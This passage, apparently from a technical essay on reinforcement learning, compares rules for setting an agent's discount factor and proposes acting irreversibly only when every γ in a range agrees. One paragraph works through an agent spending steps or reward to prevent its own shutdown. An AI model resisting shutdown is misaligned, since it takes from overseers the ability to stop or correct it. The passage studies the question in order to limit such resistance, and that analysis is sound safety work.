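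Changing γ as data arrives also makes plans inconsistent. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, treat each step as a separate decision maker that has its own discount factor and knows how the later ones will choose. In one example, the agent has γ = 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 afterwards. It takes a reward of 4 and moves to a state where it stays forever, earning 3 per step. An agent with γ fixed at either 0.1 or 0.8 would not make that move. The first decision maker makes it because the next one would otherwise give up immediate reward for later reward.

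As with the growing schedules, an agent whose horizon starts short is least careful about traps early on, so its designers need another safeguard during that time.

### Agreement across a range

Since none of these rules gives a single reliable value, a designer could specify a range of discount factors. The agent would take an irreversible action only if it was optimal for every γ in the range. Otherwise it would choose a reversible action or ask a mentor. This rule is only a candidate, based on the small decision problems above and not on a learning theorem or an experiment.

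For the trap that pays 5 once, if the discount factors range from 0.5 to 0.99, the lower values favour entering and the higher ones favour staying out, so the agent stays out. If the range is 0.9 to 0.999, every value favours staying out. If it is 0 to 0.7, every value favours entering. The longest horizon in the range therefore determines whether the agent takes an action that brings a one-off gain but a lasting loss.

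If an irreversible improvement requires a one-time loss of reward, the rule allows it only when the gain exceeds the loss within the shortest horizon in the range. Suppose the agent can give up 50 units of reward once to raise its reward permanently from 1 to 2 per step, starting at the next step. This is worthwhile when H is above 51. If the range covers horizons from 10 to 1,000, the agent has to decline, even if it will run for a million steps. The rule therefore prevents some valuable actions as well as harmful ones.

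It could also limit resistance to shutdown. In an earlier example, spending 50 steps to prevent a shutdown 100 steps away was worthwhile only when γ was above about 0.9904. With a range from 0.9 to 0.999, the agent wouldn't spend those steps if the designer had classed disabling the switch as irreversible. Resistance that requires little sacrifice is harder to rule out, since giving up 8 units to prevent an immediate shutdown would be worthwhile at every γ in the range.

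The agent has to check the whole range, not just its ends. In the earlier three-option example, option A is best at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 but not at γ = 0.4. The agent can check the whole range when the environment is finite and known.

Requiring agreement across the range of γ doesn't protect against other mistakes. In the irreversible leap with a 70% chance of success, the horizon cancels out, so leaping is better at every γ and the rule permits a 30% chance of ruin. If a ten-step inspection is available and the range extends above 0.975, the agent can't leap without inspecting first, but it can leap after a good result. The rule also doesn't correct a wrong belief about which action is fatal. The designer must therefore supply a good model and a list of irreversible actions as well as the range. Sometimes waiting is irreversible too, and then there may be no action that is best at every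 γ.

### The same machine under each rule

The rules can give very different horizons for the same system. For example, a machine might make one decision per second. Its principals discount by 3% a year, and its average life is equally likely to be 2 years or 20. The slowest repair of a failure so far took a week, and the designer wants such a failure to reduce the machine's remaining value by less than 10%. A simulator supplies a million samples of each action in each state.

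| Basis for the horizon | What somebody must know | Who could supply it | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | How much later outcomes matter | The principals | 1.07 billion steps (34 years) |
| Survival | Hazards outside the agent's control | Engineers with failure records | 347 million steps (11 years) |
| Environment | The longest recovery time | People who repair the equipment | 5.7 million steps (66 days) |
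| Data | That every state is reachable | Whoever builds the simulator | 1,024 to 524,288 steps (17 minutes to 6 days) |
| Agreement | A range, and which actions are irreversible | The designer | All horizons in the range |

The longest and shortest horizons in the table differ by a factor of about a million. A designer who had no reason to trust one basis over another could use these two horizons as the ends of the range in the agreement rule. If the machine's safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, it would then refuse any single reward below about a billion that led to permanent ruin. It would also have to decline every irreversible improvement that took more than 17 minutes to make up for the reward lost at the start.
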